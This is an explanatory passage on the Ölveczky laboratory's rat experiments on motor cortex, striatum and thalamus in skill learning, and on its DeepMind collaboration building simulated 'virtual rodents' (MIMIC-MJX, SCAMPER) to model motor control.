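Lesions of the sensorimotor striatum destroyed the skill. The rats could still press the lever, but they lost their individual routines and fell back on the simple presses that all rats make early in training. The sensorimotor striatum therefore seems to shape the learned movement, while circuits further down can produce a basic press by themselves.

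Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, asked which inputs to this region matter. They used two viruses to silence the motor cortex neurons that project to the striatum without disabling the whole motor cortex. They injected the first into the striatum, where it entered nerve fibres and travelled back to the cell bodies, carrying the gene for an enzyme that works as a genetic switch. They injected the second into the motor cortex, carrying a gene for part of the tetanus toxin. This gene becomes active only in cells that contain the switch. The toxin cuts a protein that neurons need to release their transmitter, so only cells reached by both viruses were silenced.

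Rats treated this way before training never learned the task, even though the method silenced only about half of the targeted neurons in the infected area. Some still had not learned it after 60,000 trials, while the control rats needed about 18,600 on average. Rats that received the toxin virus without the switch learned normally. But silencing the same pathway after rats had learned the skill did not affect their performance.

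Silencing the thalamic input, by contrast, destroyed the learned routine in trained rats, and they could not relearn it. The silencing was long-lasting, so the kind of temporary disruption that Otchy described is unlikely to explain the loss. The table combines these results with those of the earlier lesion studies.

| Part of the circuit disabled | Learning the task | Performing the learned skill |
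|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | Rats failed to learn | Largely unaffected |
| Motor cortex neurons projecting to the striatum | Rats failed to learn | Unaffected |
| Thalamic neurons projecting to the striatum | Rats failed to relearn | Lost |
| Sensorimotor striatum | Rats failed to learn | Lost |
| Neighbouring, associative striatum | Slow start, then normal | Largely unaffected |

Rats without a somatosensory cortex, the area that processes touch and body position, also learned normally. This makes it less likely that any large loss of cortical input to the striatum would prevent learning.

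Wolff and colleagues also injected the striatum with ZIP, a drug that reverses the strengthening of synapses, and this disrupted the learned skill. They concluded that part of the motor memory lies in the striatum, at synapses other than those from the motor cortex. Candidates include the synapses from the thalamus and those between striatal neurons. On this account, the motor cortex guides changes at other synapses while the rat learns, and afterwards the thalamic signals are enough to drive the routine. The team acknowledged that the silenced neurons also send branches to other places, including the thalamus and spinal cord, so some of their contribution to learning could come through those branches rather than the direct route from cortex to striatum.

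In 2025 the laboratory reported in *Nature Neuroscience* that the sensorimotor striatum encodes learned movements differently from natural ones. This finding fits the lesion results, in which rats lost their learned routines but kept the ordinary movements of their species. It also means that finding movement signals in a region doesn't establish that the region plays the same role in every kind of behaviour.

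### A piano for rats

The lever task trains one fixed routine. A pianist can play a practiced piece from memory, but can also read unfamiliar music and choose each note from the page. To compare these two kinds of performance, the laboratory built a "piano" with three levers. A rat had to make three presses in the right order, never pressing the same lever twice in a row. This rule allows 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 sequences, so a rat guessing among them would succeed 8.3% of the time.

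The correct sequence never changed in the automatic version, but in the flexible version it changed every six trials. Lights showed the rat which lever to press in the first three of each six, and it had to remember the sequence for the other three.

Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, lesioned the motor cortex of six rats that had practised only one automatic sequence. Performance dipped briefly, but five of the six returned to their earlier level within days, and each still moved in its own characteristic way. The sixth had used a contorted posture to reach the levers, which may have demanded finer control.

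Seven rats trained on the flexible task did much worse. Their success rate fell to about chance, whether they followed lights or memory, and a month of further training did not restore it. They could still press single levers easily. Barriers separated the levers, so the rats could hardly hit the wrong one by accident, and most errors came from turning to the wrong lever and pressing it. The rats could no longer put familiar movements in the order shown by the lights or learned from memory.

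These seven rats had also practised an automatic sequence in separate sessions. They had learned it just as well as the first group had and moved in much the same way, but the lesions ruined that sequence too. Practising the flexible task had evidently kept the automatic sequence dependent on the motor cortex.

Mizes and colleagues explained this with an artificial neural network. One part of the network represented the motor cortex and received the cues. Another represented the striatum and received only signals from the cortical part and information about the current movement. Whenever the network earned a reward, the striatal part strengthened the link between the movement just made and the next one. If movement A always led to B, the striatal part gradually learned to produce B by itself, and removing the cortical part then did no harm. If A sometimes led to B and sometimes to C, the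 link from A was not enough to select the next movement, so the network still needed the cortical part.

The model reproduced all three lesion results, but the researchers noted that this followed directly from two assumptions, the learning rule and the restriction of cues to the cortical part. The model therefore shows that the explanation is possible, but not that brains work this way. It makes the testable prediction that the interference should disappear if the two tasks use different movements, such as lever presses in one and nose pokes in the other.

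The laboratory's 2023 study of the striatum found almost the reverse. After lesions of the sensorimotor striatum, rats moved more slowly and variably but could still follow the lights in the right order. They could no longer keep to the right order when a sequence was automatic or had to be remembered. Before the lesions, striatal neurons had fired in nearly the same way whether a rat was following lights, remembering a sequence or performing one automatically, so recordings alone would have suggested that the region did the same job in all three cases.

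### What is the motor cortex for?

Lopes and colleagues argue that the motor cortex has another role besides teaching and guiding cued sequences. Their group includes Adam Kampff, who had also worked on the 2015 lever study. They had rats cross an obstacle course repeatedly, then made the obstacles collapse unexpectedly. Rats with motor cortex lesions had crossed as well as the others before the collapse but had clear trouble dealing with it. Lopes and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex makes older movement systems more robust by producing fast responses suited to unexpected situations.

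The tutor hypothesis does not predict this result, because a rat that must react at once has no time to learn a new routine. But the two ideas are compatible, and the piano experiments suggest a way to connect them. A collapsing obstacle and a changing light both require a rat to choose a movement that its previous movements don't determine. Nobody has yet shown that the same cortical mechanism handles both. The timed lever task involves neither, yet learning it also requires the motor cortex.

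Ölveczky still thinks that the motor cortex tutors other circuits. "The question has been, and continues to be, what is it teaching?" he said in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's November 2026 interview *Teacher and performer*. He is also studying how the brain switches between its cortical and subcortical ways of solving the same problem.

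## Working with AI researchers: the virtual rodent and NeuroAI, 2019–2026

Lesions had shown that a learned skill depends on the striatum, but they could not show what its neurons compute. One way to study this is to build an artificial system that does the same job as the brain, then compare how the two work internally. Ölveczky's laboratory began doing this with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, while the rat experiments continued. They built a virtual rodent, a simulated rat body that obeys physical laws. It is controlled by an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units whose connections change during training.

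### What each side brought

A lever records only when a rat presses it, so to relate neurons to movement in general, the laboratory had to track the whole animal in three dimensions. Jesse Marshall, a postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory, led the development of CAPTURE, which uses 12 cameras and reflective markers attached to the rat like tiny earrings. It can reconstruct the skeleton's pose for weeks at a time, according to Harvard Gazette's *Tech breakthrough combines motion capture and neural learning* (2021). Marshall, Aldarondo and colleagues also used it to detect behavioural changes in rats given drugs and in rats without *Fmr1*, a gene whose loss causes fragile X syndrome in people (*Continuous Whole-Body 3D Kinematic Recordings across the Rodent Behavioral Repertoire*, 2021).

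The next system, DANNCE, is a neural network that works out an animal's three-dimensional pose from video without markers. Marshall led the project with Timothy Dunn of Duke University, according to Harvard OEB's *3D deep neural network precisely reconstructs freely-behaving animal's movements*.

DeepMind had software for training simulated bodies to move through complicated surroundings, and the computing power to run it. "We simply didn't have the resources to run simulations like those," Ölveczky said in the Harvard Gazette's *Want to make robots more agile?* (2024). Matthew Botvinick, a senior director of research at Google DeepMind, thought the company's approach to building AI agents with bodies might also give insights into behaviour and the brain. Josh Merel of DeepMind and Diego Aldarondo, a graduate student who had worked on CAPTURE, were central to the project from its first paper.

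### The first virtual rodent

*Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) described a simulated rodent controlled by a neural network. Merel and Yuval Tassa built the body from measurements that Aldarondo and Marshall had taken of laboratory rats. The network could move the body in 38 separate ways, called degrees of freedom. It received joint angles and speeds, touch signals from the paws, balance signals, and a 64-by-64-pixel view from a camera on the head.

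The team trained the network with deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and adjusts its connections to earn more of a numerical reward. A single network had to learn four tasks:

- run along a corridor and jump over gaps
- collect blue orbs in a maze
- climb out of a hilly bowl
- touch an orb twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart, with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds either way

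The last task was adapted from the laboratory's timed lever task. The network received no signal identifying which task it was in, so it had to infer this from the camera images.

The network had two main parts. The core combined sensory information and learned to predict future reward. The policy used the core's output and sensory information to produce the commands that moved the body. The researchers then studied the network much as they would a brain, recording the activity of its units during 25 trials of each task. Activity in the core typically rose and fell over 1–10 seconds, while activity in the policy changed within a second.

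To find out what each part of the network represented, they sorted the virtual rodent's behaviour into 50 clusters and measured how similar the network's activity was for every pair of clusters. They made the same comparison for features of the movement, such as its speed or the forces at the joints. If clusters with similar movements also had similar activity in one part of the network, that part carried information about the movement. The policy mostly represented fast movements, and its activity was fairly similar for the same movement in different tasks. The core's activity differed much more between tasks. Even close to the output, the network's activity matched posture and behaviour more closely than forces.

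The team also ran the equivalent of a silencing experiment. When they held 64 of the 128 units in the last policy layer at their average activity, the virtual rodent could no longer perform a spinning jump properly. When they did the same to units in the core, the rodent could still perform the jump but sometimes missed the orb.

The researchers could check these results because they had trained the core to predict reward and the policy to produce movement. In a real brain, such results would be hard to interpret because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Standard neuroscience methods recovered the division of labour, which is some evidence that the methods work. However, the researchers did not compare the network with recordings from rats, and its movements would have made a close comparison difficult. The rewards specified what to achieve but not how to move, and *A latent control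 model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) points out that the 2019 network often solved its tasks with movements that did not look like a rat's.

### Teaching the body to move like a rat

For the next study, the team rewarded the network for copying real rats. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in the sensorimotor striatum and motor cortex of freely moving rats and compared the neurons' activity with that of a network imitating the same movements.

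The first step was to track the rats with DANNCE, which located 23 points on the body 50 times a second in video from several cameras. The data included 842 five-second clips of walking, rearing and grooming, about 70 minutes in all.

The second step was to fit these points to the simulated body in MuJoCo, a program that calculates how bodies move under gravity and other forces. The tracked points are on the animal's surface, but the simulation requires the angles of the joints underneath. So the fitting software alternates between estimating the joint angles and estimating each point's distance from the skeleton, until the simulated points are as close as possible to the real ones.

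The third step was to train the network as an inverse dynamics model, a computation that turns a desired movement into the forces needed to produce it. For one limb segment turning about one joint, the calculation is short:

τ = I·α + m·g·r·cos θ

Here τ is the turning force at the joint, I is the segment's resistance to turning, α is the desired angular acceleration, m is the segment's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The distance from the joint to the segment's centre of mass is r, and θ is the segment's angle to the horizontal.

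Suppose, with invented numbers, that the segment weighs 5 grams, is 3 centimetres long and has to accelerate at 100 radians per second squared. If it starts horizontal, the joint must supply a torque of about 0.89 millinewton-metres, most of it to hold the segment up. If it hangs straight down, 0.15 is enough. The same acceleration can require about six times as much torque in one posture as in another. A whole rat has dozens of joints that affect one another, so the network learned the conversion by trial and error instead of using a formula.

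The network received the movement it was supposed to make next and the current state of the body. One part, the encoder, compressed the upcoming movement into a short list of numbers. Another part, the decoder, combined that list with the state of the body and produced the forces. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, describe the reward in a later version of the system, which closely follows the earlier design. Each part of the reward has the form:

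r = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The error d is the difference between the simulated body and the real rat, and σ sets how strict the comparison is. The reward is 1 for a perfect match, 0.61 when d equals σ, and 0.14 when d is twice σ. Separate terms cover the body's position, its orientation, its joint angles, and the placement of its paws and head. According to the Harvard Gazette, the trained network could also imitate behaviours it had not been trained on.

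Finally, Aldarondo and colleagues found that the network's activity predicted the firing of the real neurons better than any feature of the rat's own movements did, in both the striatum and the motor cortex. They concluded that this result was consistent with both regions implementing inverse dynamics.

For each desired movement, the encoder produces a range of possible codes instead of a single one. This variability predicted the structure of the variability in the rats' neurons across behaviours. It also made control of the simulated body more robust, consistent with the minimal intervention principle, under which a good controller corrects only the deviations that threaten its goal. Someone reaching for a cup has to get the hand to the handle, but the elbow can take a slightly different path each time. In the songbird work, by contrast, variability was useful because the bird could learn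 from it.

The original paper reported too few neurons. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) explained in *Author Correction* that a bug had deleted some spikes from certain recordings, so their quality checks had rejected well-recorded neurons. The corrected totals are 2,654 neurons in the striatum (previously 1,249) and 1,177 in the motor cortex (previously 843). The conclusions did not change, and the effects were of similar size. This is a fairly good check on the original result, since more than half of the striatal neurons were new to the analysis.

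### Does the brain compute inverse dynamics?

If a neuron's firing follows the forces needed to move a limb, joint angles and speeds will predict it only roughly, because the same movement can need different forces in different postures. A network that has to produce those forces should predict it better. The result covers a range of natural behaviours, whereas most studies of motor control use a single task.

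But "better than any movement feature" applies only to the alternatives that the team tested. The network combines the upcoming movement with the state of the body in complicated ways, so its activity is a richer set of signals than a list of joint angles. Another network with the same inputs, trained for a different task, might predict the neurons equally well. Also, many combinations of muscle forces can produce the same movement, so the network's forces may differ from a rat's.

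The laboratory's lesion experiments are another reason for caution. The network matched neural activity in both regions, yet rats can perform the timed lever routine without the motor cortex but not without the sensorimotor striatum. Activity that looks like inverse dynamics may therefore drive the movement in one region and only reflect it in the other, or help with learning instead. Researchers could test this by using the model to predict how silencing a region would change a movement, then silencing that region in a rat.

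Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) review models of this kind in *The embodied brain*. They note that the networks often lack the wiring and physiology of real brains, and that the bodies are usually made of rigid parts without detailed muscles or sense organs. But researchers can observe and change everything in such a model, which makes it a good source of hypotheses to test in animals.

### From imitation to behaviour of its own

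In 2024 Ölveczky told the Harvard Gazette that he wanted to use virtual rats to test the laboratory's ideas about how animals learn skills. A possible next step was to have them solve tasks like those given to the real rats. The existing system was poorly suited to this because it only imitated real rats. It also needed a large computing cluster, and the team had not fully released the software.

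MIMIC-MJX, an open-source replacement, solved the practical problem. Ölveczky and Talmo Pereira of the Salk Institute are its corresponding authors. It runs thousands of simulations at once on a single graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues used it to control a simulated rat, fruit fly, mouse arm, stick insect and worm. They had the virtual rat try to follow a real rat's movements, and restarted an attempt once the simulated body had strayed too far. In the December 2025 version, about 40% of attempts were still on course after two minutes, although the virtual rat had trained on five-second clips. In a revised version the figure was about 83%, over 22 sessions from seven rats.

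The software also lets researchers reuse what the network has learned. They keep the decoder fixed, remove the encoder, and train a new network to send instructions to the decoder. The new network selects the action, and the decoder converts it into ratlike movement. Zhang and colleagues tested this on escaping from a bowl. With a simplified type of joint control, a network trained from scratch could also escape, but only 0.7% of its poses fell within the range seen in real rats, compared with 97.4% with the reused decoder.

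The virtual rat is not yet a model of how animals learn. Zhang and colleagues did not try to reproduce the course of real learning and did little to match parts of the network to parts of the brain, and the laboratory's tutor hypothesis is about both.

Another obstacle is that most experiments rarely reward an animal, so it has to try many things before it earns anything. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion*, from October 2026, introduces SCAMPER, a system meant to explore this way while still moving like a rat. The team came from Google, the Quebec AI institute Mila, McGill University, Harvard, the Salk Institute and the University of California San Diego. The contact author is Aidan Sirbu of McGill.

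SCAMPER has two networks that look at the body's current state and suggest what to do next. The "motion prior" tends to continue the present movement, which makes it easy to steer towards a goal. The "behaviour prior" reproduces more of the ways in which rats switch from one behaviour to another, such as from walking to rearing. A third network learns when to steer and when to explore:

- to pursue a goal, z = μₘ + δ
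- to explore, z = μ_b + random noise

Here z is the instruction to the decoder, μₘ and μ_b are the outputs of the motion prior and the behaviour prior, and δ is the correction the third network has learned for the task.

The two priors differ because they are trained at different times. The motion prior is trained together with the encoder, and this training pushes the encoder towards instructions that can be predicted from the body's state alone. Too much of this pressure spoils the imitation, so the team had to limit it, and the motion prior never came very close to the encoder. The behaviour prior is trained afterwards, when the encoder is fixed, so its training cannot affect the imitation. On a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, the gap from the encoder was 5.88 for the behaviour prior and 14.35 for the motion prior.

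The team then trained virtual rats to run at set speeds and compared their gaits with those of real rats on 18 measures. The table gives the average difference in standard deviations, so lower is better.

| Controller | Walk | Trot | Gallop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAMPER | 0.59 | 1.19 | 1.91 |
| MIMIC-MJX | 1.28 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Trained from scratch | 3.44 | 11.01 | 5.91 |

SCAMPER trotted and galloped even though the rats in its training data had done neither. MIMIC-MJX could not reach target speeds above 0.5 metres per second. In a foraging task, all the systems found food close to the starting point, but only the full version of SCAMPER found food far away. A version without the behaviour prior did not, which suggests that the full version succeeded because of its exploration.

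*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* proposes that researchers train rats and models on the same task and compare them throughout learning, but it does not itself compare SCAMPER with neurons. The proposed experiment would come much closer to what Ölveczky described in 2024.

ARNI, a US institute for artificial and natural intelligence funded by the National Science Foundation, gave Ölveczky and Blake Richards an award that helped pay for MIMIC-MJX and SCAMPER. AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid* lists Ölveczky as a faculty researcher at ARNI and a member of its working group on analysing video of animal behaviour.

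### The embodied Turing test

These projects belong to NeuroAI, a field that uses neuroscience to improve AI and uses AI models to understand brains. In March 2023 Ölveczky and 26 others published *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, a call for more research in the field. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador was the first author, and the co-authors included Botvinick and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

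Their main proposal was an "embodied Turing test". Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. In the embodied version, an artificial animal would have to deal with the physical world as well as a living animal of the same species. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They argued that AI was good at language and games but poor at abilities that all animals share, which evolution had refined over hundreds of millions of years. They also thought that animals were more flexible than AI and used far less energy.

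That judgement was about the AI of early 2023 and is too old to describe AI in late 2026. SCAMPER is a more recent measure for the rat, and it would not yet pass for a real one. It can run, rear and forage fairly naturally, but it cannot see or hear, it has motors at its joints instead of muscles, and it learned from about an hour of simple behaviour in an open arena.

In MIMIC-MJX, Ölveczky and his coauthors claim that learning how animals control their bodies could help engineers build more agile robots that cope better with faults. This is plausible because robots, like animals, have to turn intended movements into forces, but the evidence so far comes from simulations. They also claim that models of embodied intelligence may be a critical step towards artificial agents with more general, human-like abilities, because human intelligence grew out of circuits that evolved for sensing and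 moving. This does not show that AI has to develop the same way. Language models have acquired broad abilities without controlling a body, so at least some of these abilities do not require one.
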